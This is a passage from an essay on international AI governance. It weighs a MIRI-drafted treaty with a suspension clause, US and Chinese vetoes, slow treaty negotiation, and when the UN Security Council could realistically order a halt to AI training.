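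A treaty could bind the United States and China with their consent. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The MIRI draft includes a suspension clause that lets the technical body pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. Inspectors would already be on site, so the body could act within days without having to persuade fifteen governments that peace was under threat.

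Yet the treaty also gives the United States and China vetoes. Each can overrule the technical body, so either could cancel a pause on its own training run. Surprise inspections need both countries' agreement, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues accept this because they doubt the two countries would join otherwise, and they rely on each country's intelligence services to watch the other. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its large chip clusters, though it is hard to see who would make a nuclear power do that.

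Treaties are also slow to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START arms treaty in 1991. Nine years is 30 doublings at METR's current rate, though it would be pointless to extrapolate that far. Scher and colleagues propose starting with smaller steps, such as secure lines between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of major training runs. Advance notice would be especially useful, because nobody can suspend a training run they learn about only after it ends.

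The Council could also act after governments had reached an agreement elsewhere, as it did with the 2015 nuclear deal. If the United States and China agreed on limits for AI, the Council could extend them to countries that had not signed. This looks like the most plausible route to a broad binding halt, but the hard part, getting the two governments to agree, would come before the Council met.

### Where an order is conceivable

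Without such an agreement, the Council could realistically order a halt only in a country that has no veto and no permanent member willing to use one for it. Iran was in that position in 2006 but not in 2026. The order would also have to target a specific activity. The Council might agree to stop a training run at an undeclared data centre, a system that had already attacked other countries' networks, or a business that helped developers evade limits that other states observed. A general halt to frontier research is the least likely order, because it would be the hardest to define and check and would hurt the permanent members most.

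The objection is that such an order would bind only states without a veto. That is unfair, and it would also miss the main danger if the most capable systems are in the United States and China. Stopping a developer several years behind the leaders would do little to prevent a harm that the leaders are more likely to cause, so the order might not be worthwhile. Nuclear rules are also unequal, but Iran had joined a treaty that allowed five countries to keep their weapons. No state has accepted a similar division for AI.

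A less advanced developer may still be dangerous. It may be more careless, and if the computation needed to build today's frontier models keeps falling threefold each year, it will be able to build them fairly soon. That justifies including smaller countries in a halt, but not starting with them. If the United States and China had already stopped their largest training runs and let each other's inspectors confirm it, a third country could hardly say that the Council was singling it out. If the two were still training, the third country's government could repeat most of what Zarif said in 2006, with more justification.
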